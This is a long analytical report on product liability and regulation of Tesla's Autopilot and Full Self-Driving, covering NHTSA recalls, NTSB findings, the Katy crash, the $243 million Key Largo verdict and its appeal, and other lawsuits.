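NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot by drivers. This count does not account for mileage, so it does not show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving. The word "foreseeable" is important for liability because the federal regulator used it, rather than a plaintiff's lawyer.

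In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but it sent out a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers switched on the steering feature, and suspensions for drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether the update was adequate. The agency had identified 20 crashes in updated cars, and Tesla let drivers decline or reverse part of the fix. The IIHS study of first-time Tesla users predates this update, but it also gives reason to doubt that alerts would be enough.

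NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which is also Level 2. In March 2026 it opened an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, upgrading an earlier inquiry into how the system handles poor visibility. A separate evaluation of about 2.88 million vehicles covers traffic violations such as running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. In July 2026, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* still described the visibility inquiry as one step short of a forced recall.

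### When the data contradict the driver

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, reached the end of a residential street, where traffic has to turn right. It went straight at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, Michael Butler, told paramedics that the car was on Autopilot and told police that he was using Full Self-Driving. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) cites an arrest affidavit that says Butler was making a food delivery, changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". Tests found no alcohol or common street drugs.

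Tesla's head of AI disputed this almost immediately, saying without offering evidence that the system was not engaged at the time of the crash, Transport Topics reported. Within four days, Tesla released vehicle data showing that Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to the floor, according to the local news site Covering Katy. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) support Tesla on the main point. Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. NTSB has not explained how much the system was still steering after that.

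Avila's daughter and son-in-law had by then sued both Tesla and Butler for more than $1 million plus punitive damages (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). They argue that the technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop, and that Tesla's marketing was deceptive. The pedal data weaken the first argument considerably, because a driver who floors the accelerator has taken control of the car's speed. A jury is likely to put more of the fault on that driver.

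But the data show only how far the accelerator was pressed, not why. Butler could have pressed it to the floor deliberately, mistaken it for the brake, or lost consciousness with a foot on it, and the reading would be 100% in each case. Speeding deliberately would be reckless and mistaking the pedal would be careless, but a sudden collapse that nobody could have foreseen may not be a fault at all. The data contradict Butler's claim that the car was driving itself but are consistent with Butler's claim to have passed out.

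The family could also base its case on the car's design, asking why a car in an assisted mode accepted full throttle on a 30 mph street, or whether it should have noticed an unconscious driver. Tesla can credibly answer the first question by saying that drivers must be able to override the software and may need to accelerate hard to escape a collision. The Philadelphia crash is only a partial precedent, because NTSB criticised Ford for allowing BlueCruise to cruise well above the speed limit, whereas in Katy the driver caused the speed by pressing the accelerator.

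Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on July 1. By mid-July he had not entered a plea, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA opened a special investigation of the crash. The agency's visibility inquiry covers Butler's model of car, but the crash happened in daylight and clear weather, so a recall for poor visibility might not help prevent another like it.

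### Who holds the evidence

For about three weeks, the public had only Tesla's version of what its data showed. The NTSB then confirmed its central point using data recovered from the car. These outside checks matter because a carmaker is also a potential defendant. Electrek reports that in the Key Largo case, the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

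Most crashes get no NTSB investigation. On August 22, 2026, a Tesla crossed the grass median of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, and hit an SUV head-on, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. State police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and press coverage did not mention automation. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found a redacted report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA about the crash. It lists the car as a 2021 Model Y and its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". A family relying on the police account might never have considered suing the developer.

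The entry doesn't establish that the system was on at impact, because carmakers must report a fatal crash if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. That includes crashes in which the driver overrode the system moments earlier, as in Katy. To find out whether the software or the driver steered the Model Y off the road, the family would need the detailed data, and would probably have to sue to get them. Other crashes raise the same problem. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that an ongoing investigation had found further deaths in the same redacted records.

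In the Ford crashes, some of the evidence was never recorded. NTSB found that Ford's wireless data service did not transmit when airbags had gone off, which limited the company's ability to learn of crashes it had to report. NTSB learned of the San Antonio crash after 19 days and the Philadelphia crash after 30. None of the car's recorders stored whether the speed-limit feature was on, even though NTSB named that feature's poor integration as a factor in the Philadelphia deaths.

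A developer chooses what data the car records and later decides what to release. Missing data will usually hurt the victim more, since a plaintiff who cannot prove a defect loses. It can also hurt a careful developer, which may be unable to show that a driver ignored its alerts. The NTSB recommended federal data standards in 2017. In 2026 it closed those recommendations, rated the government's response unacceptable and issued a new recommendation to replace them.

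### Whether a long list of causes lets everyone off

NTSB attributed the Delray Beach crash to a truck driver, a car driver, a carmaker and a regulator. In the San Antonio crash, it also included the man who died, whose car may have been stopped in the middle lane because he was drunk. One objection is that such a list lets each party blame the others, and that when four parties share responsibility, none of the four feels responsible.

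A long list of causes is useful because different people control different causes. At Delray Beach, the truck driver could have yielded, the car driver could have looked up, or Tesla could have kept Autopilot from running on that road. Any one of these might have prevented the death. If the investigation had cited only the car driver's inattention, it would have led mainly to advice to pay attention, which owner's manuals already give and NTSB considers of limited effect. Ford's experience also supports listing many causes. It adopted two of the safeguards that NTSB had urged on other carmakers, road restrictions and camera monitoring, and people still died because of weaknesses elsewhere in the design.

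That is a good argument about prevention, but the objection still applies in court. Where each defendant pays only its own percentage, each additional party found at fault can reduce what the others owe. If a carmaker in Louisiana persuaded a jury to put 10% of the fault on a regulator that is immune from suit, the victim could not recover that 10% of the damages. The statute keeps the NTSB's report out of the trial, but the carmaker's lawyers can use the same facts to build the same list of causes.

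Outside court, the larger weakness is that nobody has to act on the NTSB's findings, however few causes they list. In 2020 the NTSB named NHTSA's failure to check carmakers' safeguards as a factor in the Delray Beach death. Six years later it found that the federal government still had no guidelines for designing Level 2 systems, and that the Department of Transportation's policy on automated vehicles covered only Levels 3 to 5.

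## Benavides v. Tesla: a careless driver and a defective design

The jurors in the Key Largo case had to assign each party a percentage of the blame, which the NTSB never does. They assigned 33% to Tesla and the rest to the driver, George McGee. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first fatal Autopilot case in which the victim was a third party. Tesla could still blame the driver, but he was no longer the person seeking damages.

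### The last minute on Card Sound Road

McGee bought his Model S early in 2019, partly to help with the drive of about 100 miles he made two or three times a week between Boca Raton and Key Largo. The route includes Card Sound Road, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described as a mostly unlit, two-lane rural road where people walk and cars often stop at the roadside.

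On the night of the crash, Autopilot was on. It limited the car to 45 mph away from highways. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode the speed control but left the automatic steering on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

Then McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake for any of them. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed another message, which McGee was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later accepted that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds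 of driving at 62 mph.

An alarm might have saved Naibel Benavides Leon if the driver had responded quickly. Mary Cummings, a specialist in autonomous systems who testified for the plaintiffs, found from the car's video that it had detected the stop sign from 61 metres (200 feet) away. Tesla's reconstruction put the Tahoe roughly 140 feet beyond the sign. If the car could first have acted at 200 feet, and it braked as firmly as the table of takeover times assumed, it could have stopped itself just before the sign. On the same assumptions, a driver who responded to an alarm in 1.14 seconds would have stopped about 50 feet short of the Tahoe, while one who took the average 2.72 seconds would have hit it at about 44 mph.

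In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for inattention, or about once per commute. A lockout followed three warnings and was supposed to last for the rest of the drive, but the car treated shifting into Park as the end of the drive. McGee often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot, on average two and a half minutes after the lockout. On the night of the crash he had already had one lockout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have locked him out again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

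### The plaintiffs' argument

Benavides Leon's estate and Dillon Angulo did not deny that McGee was careless. Their main argument against Tesla ran as follows:

1. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it had not designed the system.
2. Autopilot checked a driver's hands rather than their attention, and its lockouts were easy to escape.
3. Both choices made drivers, including McGee, more likely to stop watching the road.
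4. Tesla could foresee this and had practical ways to reduce it.
5. The design was therefore a substantial cause of the crash, alongside McGee's carelessness.

They also argued that a car able to detect the Tahoe should have braked or sounded an alarm, whatever had distracted the driver.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to reject the plaintiffs' whole case without a trial. A judge deciding such a request reads the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour and asks whether a reasonable jury could accept it. Her June 2025 order therefore settled which arguments the jury could hear and left the jury to decide who was right.

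### Roads outside the design

Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". Card Sound Road is neither, yet the system worked there. An expert for Tesla admitted that in 2019 the company could have confined it to suitable roads. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, pointed out that the car's navigation system could already identify the class of road. The car's 45 mph limit depended on recognising that it was not on a highway, so Tesla was already using this kind of information to restrict speed.

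The plaintiffs' best comparison was Super Cruise, a partial automation system that General Motors limited to controlled highways, a method known as geofencing. Tesla replied that Super Cruise was hands-free and so needed tighter limits than Autopilot, which requires hands on the wheel. Tesla also cited SAE guidance to support its earlier argument to the NTSB that a Level 2 driver decides where to use the system. Bloom held that the jury could weigh the difference between the two systems, and that following industry standards is evidence of a sound design but does not prove it.

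After the trial, Tesla (2025) added that of the more than 70 car models with driver assistance in 2019, only one, the Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, had geofencing. This is good evidence of what ordinary buyers expected, since few would expect a limit that almost no car had. It is weaker under the risk-utility test, where one working example can show that a safer design was possible. Tesla replied that its cameras followed lane markings rather than maps, and that geofencing would have kept a useful system from careful drivers. A jury has to weigh these drawbacks of geofencing against the danger it would have prevented.

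### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the floor

Tesla said Autopilot's steering-wheel sensor was the prevailing practice for hands-on systems and that only four cars at the time used cameras to watch the driver. The sensor had detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, so a faster hands-off alert would have made no difference. Bloom answered that a driver who was not engaged even with his hands on the wheel was "precisely the problem". Cummings proposed instead a camera that monitored the driver's face, which would have been filming McGee while he was bent over the floor.

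Moore proposed a second remedy, a one-week suspension after each lockout. Tesla objected that this would have changed the timing of McGee's earlier lockouts, so nobody could say whether he would have been suspended on April 25. Bloom found the objection persuasive but left the question to the jury. In her view, McGee would either have driven more carefully to avoid losing Autopilot for a week, or driven as before and very probably lost it.

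That reasoning has a gap, because McGee might have become careful enough to avoid suspensions and still have dropped his phone once. Moore's evidence that suspensions change behaviour was also thin, because what he called an empirical study consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom allowed it as professional experience and noted that Tesla itself had since adopted a one-week suspension. Presumably Tesla thought the threat would have some effect.

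### Whether any 2019 car would have stopped

The claim that the car should have braked by itself was harder to defend. Tesla said it had designed its emergency braking and collision warnings to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The Tahoe was parked off the road with its side to the car, in the dark, and McGee had his foot on the accelerator. A car that braked for everything near the road would brake for things that posed no danger, and the car behind might hit it. Ford had a similar worry about its cruise control.

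Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo in three stages to show what other cars could do. Bloom excluded the first stage, in which the cars approached the rear of a target at 25 mph in daylight, because it was too unlike the crash. She admitted the other two, in which the cars approached the side of a Tahoe at about 60 mph at night. Harrington had switched off the cars' driver assistance, which matched the crash only if McGee's foot had disabled the relevant parts of Autopilot. The two sides disagreed about whether it had.

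Bloom let the braking claim go to the jury mainly because the consumer-expectation test does not require plaintiffs to name a better design. Tesla's publicity helped them meet that test. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in 2016 that the radar would detect any dense object in the car's path and start braking. A Tesla commercial claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen or heard any of this, but the test concerns what an ordinary consumer would expect. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

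In its post-trial motion, Tesla said that it had challenged the plaintiffs at the start of the trial to name a 2019 car that would have stopped, and that they never tried. It also argued that the car had recognised the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", software that runs in the background to collect data for future features and cannot brake or steer. If so, the systems that could brake or steer did not have access to these seemingly damning detections.

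This is a strong defence to the braking claim, but it does not address the complaints about geofencing and driver monitoring. Perhaps no 2019 car could have stopped at that intersection, but GM's limits on where Super Cruise works would have kept a driver from using it on the way there.

### McGee as the only cause

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. He knew the road and the stop sign, and had always braked there himself. He testified that reacting to the sign was his job and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that drivers used phones before Autopilot existed, that other people run the same stop sign without it, and that McGee could have crashed in a car without such a system. Cummings had no study showing that drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than others do.

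Bloom replied that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out every other possibility. Admitting that McGee might have crashed anyway is not the same as admitting that he probably would have.

A driver's carelessness can still release a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have expected it. The plaintiffs said the carelessness would have to be "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". Tesla relied on a Florida decision that denies recovery when the person responsible for an injury intentionally misused the product. McGee overrode the speed limit on purpose, but reaching for a dropped phone was closer to a reflex. His inattention was also highly predictable after 23 lockouts in three months, and the NTSB had warned about such disengagement in 2017, before Tesla sold him the car. NHTSA later criticised Autopilot for combining weak controls on drivers with a high degree of control over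 the car, but it did so five years after the crash, so its finding is weaker evidence of what Tesla could foresee in 2019.

It is harder to show that Autopilot made McGee less attentive. The logs record how often the system warned him, but they contain no equivalent count for his manual driving, and Autopilot was on for 84% to 91% of his time at the wheel. Moore inferred that McGee was more distracted with it on, because a driver who neglects an ordinary car soon drifts out of the lane. This is plausible, and it fits the later weeks of the Volvo study. On Card Sound Road, Autopilot kept steering while McGee looked down, so he had one less reason to look up.

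Tesla had a good argument about McGee's speed. It described him as aggressive rather than complacent, and a driver who holds the accelerator down to go 17 mph over the system's limit does not seem to have been made passive by automation. Better monitoring might not have slowed him. But he missed the stop sign because he was looking for his phone, and monitoring is meant to detect that kind of distraction. The jury's division of fault is consistent with both points.

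### Warnings and the dismissed claims

The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn of the danger. Tesla answered that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the danger was instead in relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which a reasonable buyer might not have found obvious.

The manual did tell drivers in several places never to depend on these features to prevent a crash, and Bloom said the wording appeared accurate and clear. McGee had not read the manual, which would normally defeat the claim. But Tesla supplied it on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that it was hard to get to, so the jury could consider whether Tesla was at fault for McGee's failure to read it. Tesla also displayed messages whenever a driver switched on Autosteer, telling them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom regarded these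 as instructions rather than warnings, because they did not mention injury or death.

The judge dismissed two other claims before trial, one of them for a manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design, but they asked her to let the claim proceed because experts had not yet settled how to classify mistakes in AI software. She called that argument "specious".

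The other claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making false statements. Florida allows that claim only to a person who relied on the statement, and neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. This rule limits bystanders' ability to sue over a developer's exaggerated marketing, but Tesla's publicity stayed in the case as evidence of what buyers expected and what Tesla knew.

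### The dispute over the car's data

Much of the evidence against the design came from the car's logs and from a video marked with what its software had detected. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding this material and of preventing the Florida Highway Patrol from obtaining the Autopilot data. Electrek reported that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla over recovered data, which suggests serious misconduct. But Tesla said in its motion that she had rejected the argument that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and had found that the plaintiffs suffered no prejudice.

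Both accounts could be accurate, because a court can penalise a party for mishandling evidence without finding that it meant to hide anything. Tesla complained that the jurors heard about the data anyway, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers presented it as a cover-up showing "consciousness of guilt". Tesla says Bloom eventually ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages, but the same jurors then awarded $200 million in punitive damages. It would be surprising if none of them had the data in mind. But the jurors also had to decide how far to trust Tesla's reading of its own logs, which was a reason for them to know how those logs came to light.

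### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. This included $70 million for Angulo, although the plaintiffs had asked for $54 million. Because Florida applies several liability, Tesla owes only 33% of the total, or about $42.6 million. The other $86.4 million is McGee's share.

Tesla owes the full $200 million in punitive damages, because the jury set that sum to punish only Tesla's conduct. If that conduct deserved punishment, McGee's carelessness does not make it deserve less. With its share of the compensatory damages, Tesla owes about $243 million in total. That is $114 million more than the plaintiffs' entire loss, even though the jury blamed Tesla for only a third of the harm.

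Bloom had allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages because the NTSB had urged Tesla to restrict where Autopilot worked, another carmaker had restricted its own system, and Tesla had the means to do the same. In *Tesla v. Banner*, earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had blocked a similar request, but Bloom found that this case had more evidence of what Tesla knew.

Where it applies, a Florida statute limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla argues that the limit should be based on its own share of the compensation, $42.6 million, which would cut the punitive award by $72 million, to about $128 million. If the limit were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million and the award would already comply. On Tesla's reading, each extra percentage point of fault assigned to McGee, the driver, would take $1.3 million off the compensation Tesla owes and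 $3.9 million off the most it could owe in punitive damages.

Tesla asked Bloom to rule that it owed nothing or, failing that, to order a new trial. If the finding of liability stood, it asked her to cancel the punitive damages, or at least to hold that the US Constitution limits them to the amount Tesla owes in compensation. It argued that compensation this large already contains an element of punishment, and that the $200 million in punitive damages is almost 10,000 times the comparable civil penalty of $21,000 per vehicle. It also asked her to cut the plaintiffs' total compensation to $69 million. The table shows what Tesla would pay in each case, in millions of dollars.

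| Outcome | Tesla's share of compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's verdict | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| The same limit, with total compensation cut to $69 million | 22.8 | 22.8 | 45.5 |
| No punitive damages, with the same cut | 22.8 | 0 | 22.8 |

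Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Even with the three-to-one limit, it would pay nearly three times that. To pay less than the offer, Tesla has to win a new trial, overturn the finding of liability or get most of the punitive damages removed.

### The appeal

Bloom refused all of Tesla's requests in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

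Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). On July 9, 2026, two groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, led one group. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other trade associations argue that the verdict turns manufacturers into insurers against reckless customers, and that Florida law forbids punitive damages against a company whose product met all the industry standards of its day.

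The other brief came from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. According to 凤凰网科技, they want the court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They say Bloom should have applied Florida's limit.

The plaintiffs had answered many of these points before the trial. They argued that Tesla "easily could have made a far less deadly" car, not that it had to make a perfect one. They answered the claim that Autopilot matched the best technology of 2019 by saying that the NTSB would not have recommended road restrictions that nobody could build. They argued that Tesla deserved punishment because it had known since 2016 that drivers misused Autopilot and had put off repairs so that its cars could keep collecting data. In July 2026 the appeal was still at the written argument stage, and Bloom's judgment remained in force.

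Tesla probably has a better chance of reducing the award than of escaping liability. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's findings of fact, and whether McGee was the only cause is largely a question of fact. But appeals judges decide for themselves what a statute means, including how to apply the three-to-one limit. The claim about automatic braking may be the plaintiffs' weak point. Tesla argues that it is entitled to a new trial if any theory put to the jury lacked enough evidence. If the judges agree, strong evidence about geofencing might not be enough to uphold the verdict.

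### Whether such verdicts make cars safer

Tesla and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argue that the verdict will lead to more deaths. Tesla says that almost any safety feature, even a seat belt, may embolden a few reckless drivers while it protects many careful ones. If a developer has to pay whenever one of those reckless drivers causes a crash, it may leave the feature out. The Chamber adds that the jury demanded more precautions from Tesla because the company had offered something new; a carmaker that sold no driver assistance in 2019 would not have faced this lawsuit.

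This is a real incentive, but the harm it does depends on whether Autopilot, as Tesla sold it in 2019, made driving safer overall. Tesla published a safety report that purported to show that it did, but the plaintiffs said the report did not reflect the true accident rates. NHTSA's crash counts cannot settle the question because they are not adjusted for mileage. If Autopilot prevented more deaths than it caused, a verdict that discourages such systems could lead to more deaths. Otherwise, the verdict would serve the purpose of product liability by discouraging carmakers from releasing a system in that form.

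Carmakers worried about a similar verdict can also change a system and keep selling it. The plaintiffs' two better-supported complaints were about where Autopilot worked and how it checked on drivers. A developer can respond to such complaints by restricting the roads where its system works, watching the driver's eyes or lengthening the lockout. GM was already selling a system with a road restriction in 2019. Tesla introduced its week-long suspension with the 2023 recall, before the verdict, which shows that the precaution was practical but not that lawsuits produce such precautions.

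Restrictions have drawbacks. Tesla says geofencing would have taken a safety feature away from attentive drivers on rural roads and reduced the data it needed to improve the system. The first point is reasonable if the feature made driving on those roads safer, though Tesla had told owners not to use it there. The second is harder for Tesla to defend, because future customers may benefit from data gathered on roads the system wasn't designed for, but people standing beside those roads bear part of the risk, and nobody asked Benavides Leon or Angulo whether they accepted it.

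The worry about innovation is more justified for the braking claim. If a company can be liable because its car failed to do something no car of its time could do, its engineers learn little from the verdict except that new features are risky. They might respond by making cars brake more often, but braking for false alarms also causes crashes.

It also has more force against the punitive damages than against the compensation. A developer can estimate roughly how many people its product will injure and set money aside for its share of their losses. It can't do the same for a penalty that might be zero, $43 million, $128 million or $200 million for one crash, depending on how judges read a statute and the Constitution. Yet compensation alone may be too weak a deterrent when the developer pays for only a third of the harm.

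Tesla would rather leave these choices to engineers and safety regulators. Regulators can compare injuries with benefits across millions of cars, while a jury sees one crash and the people it hurt. But regulators had not made these choices in 2019, and the recall came more than four years after Benavides Leon's death. A Florida bill to limit this kind of liability failed in March 2026, so juries there can still hear such cases.

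## Other lawsuits over partial automation

The Key Largo case is unusual because a jury decided it and the victims were outside the car. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the Tesla's driver. Most lawsuits over these crashes end before trial. The table compares eight other cases, all against Tesla.

| Case and year of crash | Who was hurt | What the driver did | Alleged or suspected flaw | Outcome |
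|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, 2019 | Driver injured | Used Autopilot on city streets, against the manual | Car swerved; airbag broke her jaw | Tesla won at trial, April 2023 |
| Lee, 2019 | Driver died; two passengers injured | Had been drinking, according to Tesla | Autopilot turned the wheel sharply | Tesla won at trial, October 2023 |
| Huang, 2018 | Driver died | Was probably playing a phone game | Car steered toward a barrier; exaggerated marketing | Settled, April 2024 |
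| Banner, 2019 | Driver died | Was speeding; did not steer or brake for eight seconds | Car did not brake for a crossing truck | Settled, July 2025 |
| Maldonado, 2019 | Boy of 15 in another vehicle died | Was speeding and took over too late, according to the lawsuit | Defective design; misleading marketing | Settled, September 2025 |
| Gardena, 2019 | Two people in another car died | Ran a red light at about 74 mph | Car did not stop at the light | Settled, September 2025 |
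| Story, 2023 | Pedestrian died | Drove at high speed into sun glare | Cameras could not cope with the glare | Settled, 2026 |
| Mendoza, 2023 | Driver died; his brother, a passenger, was badly hurt | Kept his hands mostly on the wheel but hit a fire truck | Defective design; misleading name and marketing | Settled, September 2026 |

The Key Largo verdict still appears to be the only one against Tesla over Autopilot as of early December 2026.

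### The two trials Tesla won

Justine Hsu's Model S veered into the median of a Los Angeles street while on Autopilot. *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash* (Nayak and Schneider, 2023) reports that she sued for negligence, fraud and breach of contract. KSL's *Tesla wins bellwether trial over Autopilot car crash* reports that she asked for more than $3 million and alleged that both Autopilot and the airbag were defective. Tesla replied that she had used Autopilot on city streets, contrary to the manual.

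According to CleanTechnica's *California Jury Exonerates Tesla In Autopilot Crash* (2023), Hsu testified that the car told her to take over only about a second before the crash. Few drivers could have done much in that time, but a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road without waiting for a prompt, and the jurors seem to have judged her by that standard. They told Reuters that driver distraction was to blame and that Tesla had clearly warned that the system did not drive itself. "It's not a self-driving car," one juror said in an interview quoted by CarExpert. The jury also found that the airbag had worked safely and that Tesla had not intentionally kept facts from her.

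The jury awarded Hsu nothing, which was a worse result for her than a finding that she was mostly at fault. Under California's pure comparative fault rule, if jurors had put 90% of the fault on her, they could still have awarded her 10% of her losses, or $300,000 on a $3 million claim.

Micah Lee's Model 3 suddenly swerved off a highway, killing him and injuring his passengers, Lindsay Molander and her young son, who sued Tesla. Their lawyer told jurors that "Autopilot went crazy" and that no driver could have made the car swerve like that. Tesla's lawyer argued that the wheel could have reached 43 degrees in the time available only if someone in the car had helped turn it. Fortune (2023) reports that Tesla also said Lee had drunk alcohol and that nobody could show Autopilot was on.

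The jury sided with Tesla by nine votes to three after four days of deliberation, according to Daily Journal's *Tesla wins defense verdict in nation’s 1st Autopilot wrongful death trial* (2023). Nine votes is the minimum for a civil verdict in California. The jurors had to decide only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering, not whether Autopilot's design made drivers inattentive, which was the main issue in the Key Largo trial. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who used to work for a self-driving startup, told Carrier Management (2023) that as a juror he "would find this confusing."

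Another law professor, Bryant Walker Smith, took both verdicts as a sign that jurors still hold the human in the driver's seat responsible. This fits what the Hsu jurors told reporters, but it fits the Lee verdict less well, since those jurors may have doubted that the software turned the wheel.

Doubt about whether the system was in control is a serious obstacle for plaintiffs. Those who blame its behaviour have to prove that it was on and that the driver had not overridden it, and the carmaker usually holds the data. In the Katy lawsuit, the accelerator reading has already weakened the family's claim that the car should have stopped itself. In the Mendoza case, the data showed that Autopilot had been running for about 12 minutes, so the two sides could argue about whether the design or the driver was to blame.

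### Punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*

Jeremy Banner died in the Delray Beach crash, which the NTSB attributed to a truck driver, Banner's inattention and Autopilot's design. Banner had switched on Autosteer about ten seconds before the impact, with the cruise control set 14 mph above the speed limit. For the last eight seconds, or about 810 feet at 69 mph, the car detected no steering, braking or acceleration from him.

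In November 2023 Judge Reid Scott, of the circuit court for Palm Beach County, allowed Banner's estate to seek punitive damages. According to the appeal court's later opinion, he gave three groups of reasons:

- Tesla knew of the risk from crossing traffic but did not change the technology or adequately warn about it, and misrepresented the technology in advertising.
- Tesla did not confine Autopilot to limited-access highways without cross traffic.
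- Tesla monitored drivers through the steering wheel instead of with a camera.

Scott called the crash "eerily similar" to Joshua Brown's in 2016, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). He thought a jury could reasonably conclude that Tesla was "acutely aware" that Autopilot failed to detect cross traffic.

In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The judges asked whether Tesla's conduct was as blameworthy as manslaughter, a test the Florida Supreme Court had applied to carmakers in 1986. Under that test, gross negligence is not enough if it means only something between ordinary carelessness and wanton misconduct. The estate had to show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driver assistance was "likely to cause death or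 great bodily injury".

The judges found no such evidence. They described Autopilot as state of the art, compliant with every industry and regulatory standard, and sold with repeated warnings. Before using Autosteer for the first time, Banner had to accept a message that the feature was meant for highways with a centre divider and no cross traffic. The judges added that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and "that did not exist".

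That last point is persuasive if the complaint is that the car should have braked for a truck crossing its path. It is weaker against Scott's other two reasons, because GM was already restricting the roads where Super Cruise worked and using a camera to watch drivers. The judges did not discuss those alternatives one by one. The warning about cross traffic can help either side. Tesla used it to tell Banner not to use Autosteer on that road, but it also shows that Tesla knew which roads were unsuitable and let the system work on them anyway.

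The reversal removed only the punitive claim, so the estate could still have asked a jury for compensation, but it settled confidentially. The settlement appeared in a court filing on July 7, 2025, just before the Key Largo trial began (Claims Journal, 2025). The opinion remains useful to Tesla because the Chamber of Commerce also argues in its Key Largo appeal brief that meeting industry standards rules out punitive damages.

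### What Tesla told its customers

Tesla's warnings helped it defend against Hsu's lawsuit, but its publicity gave other plaintiffs a separate ground for suing. If a developer exaggerates what a system can do, a driver may watch it less closely. The driver can then claim to have been misled and ask jurors to assign them less of the fault, since it may be reasonable to trust a false statement.

Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez's family sued Tesla after the Model S he was driving hit a fire truck on a California freeway at about 4 a.m. on February 18, 2023. He was traveling at roughly 70 mph, and the truck was blocking the lanes with its lights flashing. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026) cites vehicle data suggesting that he had generally kept hold of the wheel. The family said he believed the car "would drive itself", while Tesla said he had ignored warnings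 in the manual and in the car, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the misrepresentation claims proceed. He considered the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", particularly because the family alleged that Tesla employees had worried about it and that German regulators had asked for a different one. He also allowed claims over two statements Elon Musk made in 2016, that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver and that self-driving was "basically a solved problem". Mendoza's car dated from 2014, but Tesla could update its software remotely, so a buyer might have thought the statements applied to it too.

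Musk's predictions were a harder issue, because a wrong forecast is not normally fraud. Chhabria applied an exception for people who present themselves as having special knowledge, and a listener might reasonably assume that the head of a large car company has such knowledge.

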